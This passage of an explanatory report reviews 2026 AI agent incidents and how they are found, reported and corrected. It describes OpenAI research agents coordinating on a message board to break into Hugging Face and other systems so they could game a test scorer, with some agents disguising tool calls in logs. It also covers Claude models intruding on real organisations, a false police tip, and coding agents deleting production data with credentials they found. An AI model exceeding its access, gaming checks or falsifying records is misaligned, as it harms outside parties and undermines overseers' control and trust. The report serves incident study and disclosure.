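| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | A second alert led staff to find a serious compromise and rebuild the service; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July |
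| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A third alert led staff to begin stopping ExploitGym |

Monitoring raised the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff read it, traced it to the right test, and judged that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

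OpenAI handled one part of the problem quickly. On 6 July, it told JFrog, which makes the internal service's software, about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Security teams have a well-practised routine for reporting flaws to software makers, but OpenAI had no equally clear routine for handling agents that were messaging one another. It has since begun adding one to its incident plan.

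On 17 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, while investigating the third alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI had held transcripts of the attack for more than a week, but recognised the attack only after exchanging findings with Hugging Face.

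The causes lay in more than one layer. In training, the models were sometimes rewarded after using unintended means, and that behaviour became more common as training went on. The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its production harness and system prompt.

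OpenAI removed the internal service from the test environment, tightened the network controls and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also expanded automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call teams should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood. Staff also had an alert on 27 June, but they had no rule for when to stop.

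### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the record: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

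The record had gaps, though few investigators of an agent failure will get a better one. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received the fuller set only on their third visit. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. The team could not run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. The team estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

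Some of the record was also false. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had made a tool call look like a different one, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings can be true if they concern different logs, but the next investigator would have to establish which copy to trust.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. This used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. The model wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. METR expects that other errors remain.

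The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Hiding the answers would stop an agent that wants answers, but not one that wants to understand the scorer. METR's explanation is more persuasive because METR had the messages in which the agents planned the attack. But neither explanation is certain, even with the agents' reasoning available.

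METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned corrections. The account of who saw which warning, and why nobody stopped the tests, therefore comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic rereads its transcripts

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the end of the second day. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, with the earliest case dating from April. In the worst case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

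Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic had the transcripts but did not find the earliest intrusion for about three months, and no victim complained in that time. A competitor's disclosure prompted the search.

Anthropic had the transcripts but rarely reviewed all of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them as they ran. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic also didn't have sole control of the test environment, which an outside company, Irregular, had built. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines that should have been sealed off could reach the internet. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and neither company had checked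 whether this was true.

The first search missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found another set of runs with internet access. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out an intrusion in January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

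Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July, it said the incidents were closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September, it attributed them partly to the models, which had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The PocketOS agent's confession was weak evidence for a similar reason.

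Anthropic changed its view largely because it replayed the runs with edited evidence. When its researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed once it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped by itself in the original run, which Anthropic had welcomed in July, but it continued in most of the reruns. An outsider with only the transcripts could not have learned any of this. Controlling both the record and the model gave Anthropic an advantage once it started looking.

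Even so, Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training. It has since added tests for these behaviours, and a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before they start, tell the model what is out of bounds, and watch the runs live.

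### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases from the company's tests and internal use, including sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites. On 18 July 2026, during an automated exercise on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to remember a person who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The tip was discovered slowly, for reasons unrelated to hacking.

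Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions barred logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic, as the deployer, left that gap in the instructions, and the model invented the memory.

The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on Wednesday 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it, longer than the two-month delay that the police criticised in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Fortune gives no date on which Anthropic first noticed the tip, so the delay can't be divided between finding it and reporting it. Better monitoring would shorten the time to find a tip, and a deadline for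 telling affected parties would shorten the time to report it.

The police had a copy of the tip all along, but their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The spam filter prevented harm but also ensured that nobody would complain.

Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government websites and notified each agency. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

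### What the incident counts include

Published totals for these events differ mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Three, from Anthropic in July | Intrusions by Claude in Irregular's test environments, over six runs | The January case, which Anthropic had not yet found |
| Four, from Anthropic in September | The same three and the January case, over seven runs | The UK government's tests and the milder cases published in October |
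| Nine of 43 runs, from the UK AI Security Institute | Runs in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations | Anthropic's own tests |
| Four categories, from Anthropic in October | Kinds of unintended action, each of which can cover several events | The cybersecurity incidents above |
| One, from OpenAI | The whole Hugging Face campaign, by about 700 agents | OpenAI's other reports |
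| Six, from OpenAI in September, as Fortune relates | Reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour | Any behaviour that OpenAI had not written up |

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the nine runs, about 21% of the institute's total. Anthropic's own rate was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, while Anthropic's total covers every run in which access might have been possible, so the higher rate does not show that Claude behaved far worse in the institute's tests.

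OpenAI's single incident also had at least three victims. Besides Hugging Face, its agents used a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. CBS News reported that OpenAI had found three additional incidents, but these may overlap with the six reports that it published in September, so adding the two figures could count some events twice. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions researchers who say that OpenAI's agents used at least ten undisclosed sites, though using a site does not necessarily harm anyone.

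All the companies' figures have a more basic limit because they include only what someone has found. Anthropic's total rose from three to four without a new intrusion, because its staff had opened another set of old files.

### Who noticed first

How soon a failure was discovered depended less on how much the company had recorded than on whether the failure affected anyone outside the company who could tell something was wrong.

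| Failure | Began | First to notice | Time until the company fixed it or recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's forgetting bug | 26 March 2026 | Users | 15 days |
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | 5 August 2025 | Users | 30 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months |
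| Intrusion by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | About seven months |

Anthropic learned from six months of complaints to take its users' reports more seriously, but an organisation that doesn't know an agent has been inside its systems can't report it. The company with the transcripts has to look for such failures itself, and there are so many transcripts that automated monitors will read most of them. However, when Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the old incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that the internet was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

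Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept the tasks in use longer. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing warnings.

Reading everything is also expensive, and a company has a reason to put it off. According to The Next Web, Europe's duties to report serious AI incidents begin only when a company knows about one. Until someone reads the transcript, the company doesn't have to report the incident, and the people affected aren't told.

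## Getting a report to the company that can fix the cause

Users and outside companies often notice a failure first, but their reports help only if they reach a company that can fix the cause. Crane tagged Railway's chief executive on X within minutes of the PocketOS deletion. Most people whose agent has failed start with a feedback command, a support address or a public forum.

They also have to choose which company to report to, and they may choose the wrong one, because users typically blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 coding tasks with the same model throughout. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls but did not solve significantly more tasks. A customer who complained to the model provider about the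 rising bill would have contacted the wrong company, since only the harness had changed.

### Reports sent from inside the product

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the `/feedback` command in Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The user can open a public GitHub issue at the same time. Anthropic makes both the harness and the model, so nobody has to forward the report to another company. But the command is off by default for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

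Claude Code also prompts some users to rate a session and may then request the transcript. A user who agrees sends it along with any sub-agent transcripts and the raw session log. Anthropic keeps these for up to six months. Its engineers could use them to find a bug in the harness, but the company promises not to train models on them.

Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Anthropic's chat product sends Anthropic the whole conversation, except for raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Google Drive. If a connector gave Claude the wrong file, the report may not show it. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's and customer's identifiers before using it, which protects privacy but makes it hard to ask the sender a question.

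OpenAI's Codex has its own `/feedback` command. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, the command sends Codex's maintainers the logs or diagnostics the user chooses to include. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a reply in its instructions for these commands.

Cursor's support staff work from a request ID, a code that lets them find one request in Cursor's internal systems. Cursor's *Reporting a bug* asks users to post the ID on the company's forum or email it. In the forum thread *Getting unexpected error with request id*, a reply came in only about a day and explained that the request had apparently never reached Cursor's servers.

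The request ID is much less useful for diagnosing an agent's behaviour if the customer had Privacy Mode on. Support staff can see which model ran and whether a tool failed, but not which one, and they cannot read the conversation. According to an older Cursor help page, *Getting a Request ID*, business customers had the mode on by default. Turning it off afterwards does not reveal the earlier request, so Cursor tells users to turn on data sharing, repeat the actions that caused the problem and send the new ID.

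Reproducing the failure is reasonable advice for a broken button, but at PocketOS it would have meant letting the agent delete another database. Doing it safely would require a fake volume and a token with no access to real systems. The ID also has no meaning outside Cursor, so Anthropic could not use it to find the model's part of the run. Someone at Cursor would have to forward the report with an identifier that Anthropic recognised.

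A company may reply promptly to a report without giving a useful answer. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page includes a case from April 2025 in which users complained that Cursor kept logging them out. The company's AI support bot, Sam, reportedly told them this was due to a login policy, which did not exist, and some users cancelled their subscriptions.

### Public trackers and public posts

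A public issue tracker lets people at every layer read the same report, although the sender has to remove private data first. But it is hard to get anyone to read the report. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 14,804 issues in Claude Code's public tracker, 7,988 in Gemini CLI's and 3,883 in Codex's. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the harness projects they studied received issues faster than they closed them.

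*Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) measured what happened to 513 GitHub reports, such as complaints that a screen reader could not find the agent's latest answer.

| Tool | Reports | Closed | Closed reports marked "completed" | Reports with a maintainer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | 122 | About 87% | 66.0% | 66.4% |
| OpenCode | 57 | 84.2% | 58.3% | 19.3% |
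| Claude Code | 263 | About 87% | 11.3% | 4.2% |
| Codex | 71 | 33.8% | 66.7% | 2.8% |

Copilot and Claude Code had about the same share of their reports closed, but in very different ways. People closed most of Copilot's, while automated accounts closed 73.8% of all Claude Code reports, typically after about a month. A reporter who saw only the word "closed" could easily think somebody had looked into the problem.

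These figures are the best available measure of which companies answer reports, but they cover only visual accessibility. A company might respond faster to a report of a deleted database. Staff can also read a report and fix the problem without commenting, and a "completed" status does not prove that the fix worked. Copilot's high rate may partly reflect who filed its reports. Five people filed 44.3% of them, and Haque suggests that they may have been testing the product regularly.

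A social media post contains whatever evidence its author selects, and its reach depends on the author's audience. Crane's post reached both managers and customers of Railway, the hosting platform. One customer, sungkhum, who had lost nothing, linked to the post on Railway's support forum and asked whether the company would protect backups from deletion. A reply on Railway's behalf described the new 48-hour recovery window. Cursor and Anthropic are not known to have responded to the post.

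### Bounties and safety forms

A security bounty pays outsiders to report flaws that an attacker could use. The programme has to decide whether to pay, so the sender is more likely to get an answer than with a feedback button. But many failures are outside its scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for disclosing flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. The policies accepted vulnerabilities in AI systems most consistently (91%) and excluded problems with AI features most often (50%).

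The PocketOS deletion would be awkward to report to a bug bounty program because there was no attacker. Anthropic's disclosure form, which HackerOne runs, is for vulnerabilities. Cursor takes security flaws by email and ordinary bugs on its forum. A reporter could call the agent's use of a forgotten token a security problem, but a reviewer could fairly answer that the token was valid and the user had started the agent.

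OpenAI offers a separate form for safety problems, mainly content that breaks its policies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found no process for sharing reports from OpenAI's form with other affected organisations. Eight of the 12 systems had such a process, and only three allowed anonymous reports.

### Flaws that several providers share

Some flaws affect many models. For example, the same adversarial text may get several companies' models to ignore their safety training. Researchers who had found such flaws asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and Longpre and colleagues often named several places with different forms. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, while the form at MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53.

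If a researcher tells only one provider about a flaw, other affected providers may never hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can receive one report, contact each affected company and help agree when to publish. CERT already handles some AI cases, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about coordinators like it.

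Their definition of a flaw, informed by an earlier paper by Longpre and others (2025), covers any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It requires neither actual harm nor intent to harm. Railway's missing undo and an agent's habit of using any token it finds would both count.

FLARE-AI presents a reporting form of the same name, built after consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first three questions establish whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material, which the form redirects to the proper authorities because even possessing it can be illegal. The form then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can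 download the file without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to chosen developers, coordinators and databases at the same time.

This would save a reporter a lot of work. We don't yet know whether it leads to faster fixes, because the evidence so far comes from expert feedback and trials in which security researchers entered real flaws. The form can suggest recipients based on the model named in a report, but naming Claude Opus 4.6 would not lead it to suggest Railway, the hosting platform. The listed recipients are AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, so somebody would still have to contact Railway.

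Sending details of an unfixed flaw to more people also gives attackers more chances to obtain them. That risk is serious for text that defeats many models' safeguards, but smaller for an accident such as PocketOS's, where the platform's documentation already described the dangerous behaviour.

### Failures that the recipient cannot reproduce or share

A report can stall even at the right company if engineers can't reproduce the failure. The model may make the destructive choice only occasionally, and the harness may have changed since the accident. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. An engineer who tries to reproduce a two-week-old failure on the current version could be testing a harness dozens of releases newer than the one that failed.

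The company's usual tests can pass even when the agent has a problem. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced examples of declining quality in Qwen Code to particular changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Those checks tested whether the code worked, not whether the agent behaved well.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed reports to state the model, its version, the location and how the user reached it, such as through a website, an API or a product like Cursor. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Developers also wanted an easier way to supply a session identifier than copying it by hand.

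Sometimes a company has the evidence but isn't allowed to share it. A harness maker that promises a customer privacy cannot simply forward the customer's transcript to the model provider. Organisations with zero data retention never see Claude Code's request to share a transcript. The deployer is usually best placed to get around this, because it can send the same file to both the harness maker and the model provider. But it may have made privacy promises to its own customers. A PocketOS transcript could contain renters' names and payment details, which neither Cursor nor Anthropic would need.

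Before uploading a transcript after a session survey, Claude Code removes keys and tokens that match known patterns, but leaves source code and file contents as they are. A token in an unfamiliar format could get through, so before sharing a transcript, the sender should revoke any token that appears in it.

### When the recipient is also a competitor

Detailed failure reports can reveal commercial secrets. A harness maker may have to show how it builds the model's context, and a model provider that replies in detail may reveal weaknesses in its training. Companies can share such details more easily with a supplier or customer than with a rival, and Cursor became both a customer and a rival of its model providers.

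SpaceX announced a $60 billion deal for Anysphere, Cursor's parent, in June 2026 and completed it in August (Shah and Kalia, Reuters). SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google (Fortune, 2026). It was already training a model jointly with Cursor. By the time OpenAI gave notice, Cursor was offering Grok 4.5. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) describes that model as built with SpaceX's AI division.

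OpenAI's stated reason for leaving was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It wrote that X had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought X, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. It did not give competition as a reason. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed, until 12 November, but said it would not provide future models to Cursor.

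For failure reports, losing the contract may matter more than losing the model. OpenAI said it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to ensure compliance and make the integration safe at scale. The Cursor contract is not public, so outsiders don't know whether it named contacts for failures or allowed the companies to exchange logs. Any such arrangements could end with the contract. OpenAI offered developers help with the transition but announced nothing about failures the two companies might still be investigating.

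The break does not have to cut users off completely. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reported that developers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI with their own keys. Those developers are OpenAI's customers and can complain to it directly, which might work better than going through Cursor. But Cursor, which OpenAI distrusts, would still hold the harness's part of the record, and neither company would have much reason to help the other test a joint failure. If OpenAI fixed a problem only in a newer model, the fix would also not reach Cursor's users through the old contract.

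The practical effect may be small, because Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic. OpenAI's decision did not affect Claude models, such as the one the PocketOS agent used. State of AI reported that an Anthropic co-founder responded to the break by promising more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, and that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX. Rivals that do this much business together have a reason to answer each other's engineers, though neither has announced a procedure for doing so.

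### What the public databases record about PocketOS

Public incident databases are meant to remain useful despite such disputes, since anyone can read them. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page mentions the broad token, the staging task and Railway's help in recovering the data. It lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers, PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as harmed parties.

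The entry lists the API of Railway, the hosting platform, among the "implicated systems" but gives the company no role, although Railway made the only known correction. Anyone counting incidents in the database by developer or deployer would therefore miss Railway. Longpre and colleagues also found that the database had no process for sharing reports with affected vendors. In early December, the entry still had only three reports attached.

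The OECD's monitor is less reliable on this case. Its AI-generated entry on the deletion is listed under real estate, perhaps because the summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform" without mentioning cars. It also attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task", but that diagnosis would need a trace to support it. The entry labels the harm economic and reputational, which is fair but would not help an engineer.

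Both databases are useful for finding similar cases. The AI Incident Database's page on Cursor lists PocketOS alongside a ransomware operator who reportedly used Cursor's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help break into companies. An engineer would still have to separate the accident from the crime, because incidents involving the same product don't necessarily share a cause. Neither entry gives the harness version, the context the model received, the permission settings, a request identifier or any measure of how often the failure recurs. Cursor and Anthropic would need those details to test a correction.

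### A model report for PocketOS

The following report is invented, but it is based on the public facts. PocketOS could have sent it to Cursor, Anthropic and Railway on Monday 27 April 2026, after recovering its data. "To add" marks details that PocketOS would have to get from its own files or from a recipient.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Jer Crane, PocketOS; deployer and user |
| Recipients | Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, all receiving the same text |
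| Type of report | Harm has occurred. No known attacker. |
| Date | Friday 24 April 2026. To add: exact time and time zone. |
| Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor. To add: Cursor version, operating system, model settings, and whether Cursor or PocketOS supplied the model key. |
| Task | Routine work in the staging environment |
| Expected behaviour | Stop at the credential mismatch and ask the user |
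| Actual behaviour | The agent found a Railway account token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume. The live database was on that volume. |
| Authority | PocketOS created the token to manage web addresses. It did not know the token could delete volumes. |
| Approval | To add: whether Cursor's guardrails were on, whether commands ran automatically, and whether anyone approved this one |
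| Harm | Three months of bookings unavailable for about two days. Rental companies lacked records for arriving customers. Railway has since recovered the data. |
| Evidence attached | The deletion command, and the agent's later explanation, which nobody has verified. To add: the transcript from before the deletion, without customer data or the token. |
| Identifiers | To add: Cursor request ID, Anthropic request ID, Railway request ID and volume ID |
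| Privacy settings | To add: whether Cursor's Privacy Mode was on, and whether zero data retention applied |
| How to reproduce | Use an empty volume and a test token in an unrelated file. Create the same mismatch and run the agent many times. Do not connect it to live data. |
| Frequency | One deletion observed; failure rate unknown |
| Possible causes | The model uses credentials it finds outside its task; the harness does not block the request; the token permits too much; the platform deletes at once. |
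| Request to Cursor | Preserve the run's records. Explain which guardrail should have applied and why the command ran. |
| Request to Anthropic | Preserve any retained inputs and outputs. Measure how often the model uses the token in the test above. |
| Request to Railway | Preserve the API log. Confirm whether API deletions will become recoverable, and whether a token can manage web addresses without being able to delete volumes. |
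| Public disclosure | Crane described the incident on X on 25 April |
| Reply | Name a person responsible and give a date for the findings. Tell the other recipients about any correction and how to test it. |

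## What each layer can change and whether the change lasts

A report like the one for PocketOS could lead to a correction at any layer. Corrections differ in how quickly a company can make them, how many people they protect and what can later undo them.

| Layer | Typical correction | Usual speed | Who benefits | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Make deletion reversible; offer narrower tokens | Days to months | Every customer of the platform, whichever agent they use | A destructive operation that the change doesn't cover |
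| Harness: permission check | Block a command or require approval | Days | Everyone who installs the update and leaves the check on | A user who turns on full access |
| Harness: prompt | Tell the model to ask before deleting | Hours | Everyone using that version | A rewritten prompt, or a new model that responds to it differently |
| Model provider | Retrain the model and release a new one | Weeks or months | Every product that adopts the new model | The next model, or a customer who keeps the old one |
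| Deployer | Replace a key, separate the backups, save a standing instruction | Minutes | One organisation | A new key, a new project or a colleague who doesn't know the rule |

Even a quick fix can take effect slowly if it depends on customers to act. Railway's undo protected everyone as soon as the company changed its servers. A narrower token would help only customers who created one and revoked the old one, because a forgotten token keeps its full permissions until someone revokes it.

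### Deleted files in Codex

OpenAI makes both the model and the harness in Codex, and its agents have deleted users' files under several successive models. Published sources show what happened to some of the corrections.

When GPT-5-Codex couldn't apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. A user who interrupted it between the two steps lost the file. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI promised to limit risky sequences of edits within a week, but left the behavior itself to be corrected in future models.

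OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run. OpenAI trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added a prompt to Codex CLI about settling such conflicts with the user, and built a test to measure the result.

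On 7 March, a Windows user running GPT-5.4 with full access found files missing from the project, the desktop and other folders. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (OpenAI Developer Community, 2026), the user blames the agent and calls the loss "another confirmed case".

A bigger wave of complaints followed the release of GPT-5.6 in July. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three developers' losses. Joey Kudish said the model had finished his task correctly before it began a cleanup. Bruno Lemos lost a live database after the model ran "destructive integration tests", according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026). Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* attributes that loss to a sub-agent that misread `$HOME`, the variable that holds the folder's location.

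Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, explained on OpenAI's behalf in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that the model would try to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had turned on full access and ran Codex without its sandbox or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands. The explanation fits Shumer's loss but doesn't account for Lemos's database.

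Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reported that by 16 July, a week after the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had promised a new developer message, more guidance towards safer permission modes and extra safeguards in the harness. An anonymous summary by 0dev later listed stricter checks on deletion commands and further safety training among the fixes. If that summary is right, OpenAI changed the prompt, the harness and the model in response to one kind of accident.

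OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before the release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, it searched hidden files for credentials that the user had not authorised it to use, much as the PocketOS agent had. OpenAI released the model and advised users to supervise it, particularly on long tasks.

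### Measuring destructive actions

OpenAI's test of destructive actions checks whether a coding agent can work without overwriting someone else's changes. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also reports a harder test, in which the agent must undo its own work after a long run while leaving the user's work intact. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions, GPT-5.5 card | Same measure, GPT-5.6 card | Undid its own work perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
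|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | – | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the test OpenAI had built to check its training, but worse on the harder test. The training had taught the model to leave a user's edits alone in one kind of situation, and this did not carry over to long cleanups.

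GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped to 0.83 after OpenAI changed how it kept models from overwriting data. It had previously used extra cautious prompts, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead so that the model could work more independently. Sol and GPT-5.5 tied at 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required the agent to finish the task. The drop is modest, and GPT-5.5's score differs by 0.02 between the two cards, but it shows that the next model may not keep an improvement.

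GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in simulated workplace software, where GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI added a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to get the user's approval, the rate was 0.0% for all four models tested. Adding these instructions therefore reduced Sol's rate as much as switching to Astra did.

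That result doesn't extend to every kind of harm. The policy cut Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's rate was only 3.4% without the policy. The zero was also measured in office software, so it is weak evidence about the command line, where the July deletions happened.

Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to PocketOS. The agent runs into a barrier it should respect, such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards, but 19% is still a high rate.

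Anthropic tests its models for destructive actions in production environments. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database 17 days later. Anthropic had already measured this kind of failure in Opus 4.6 and reduced it in a newer model, but that did not help customers still running Opus 4.6.

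Later Claude models have a mixed record. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 still took some in pursuit of users' goals, and Anthropic found signs in its internal activity that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them. If it did, explaining the rule again may not help much.

### How a failure becomes training data

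A model provider can train on the failed run. It removes private details, marks what the model should have done, and rewards the better action in training. The customer's contract determines whether it may do this. Under their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic train on API customers' inputs and outputs only if the customer opts in. Individual subscribers can usually allow or refuse training in their settings.

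The provider can also recreate the pattern without using anyone's data. For example, to create the simulated user in GPT-5.3-Codex's training, OpenAI needed to know that conflicting edits triggered destructive behaviour, but it didn't need any customer's code. A report that clearly describes the circumstances can therefore be enough, even if the sender can't share the transcript.

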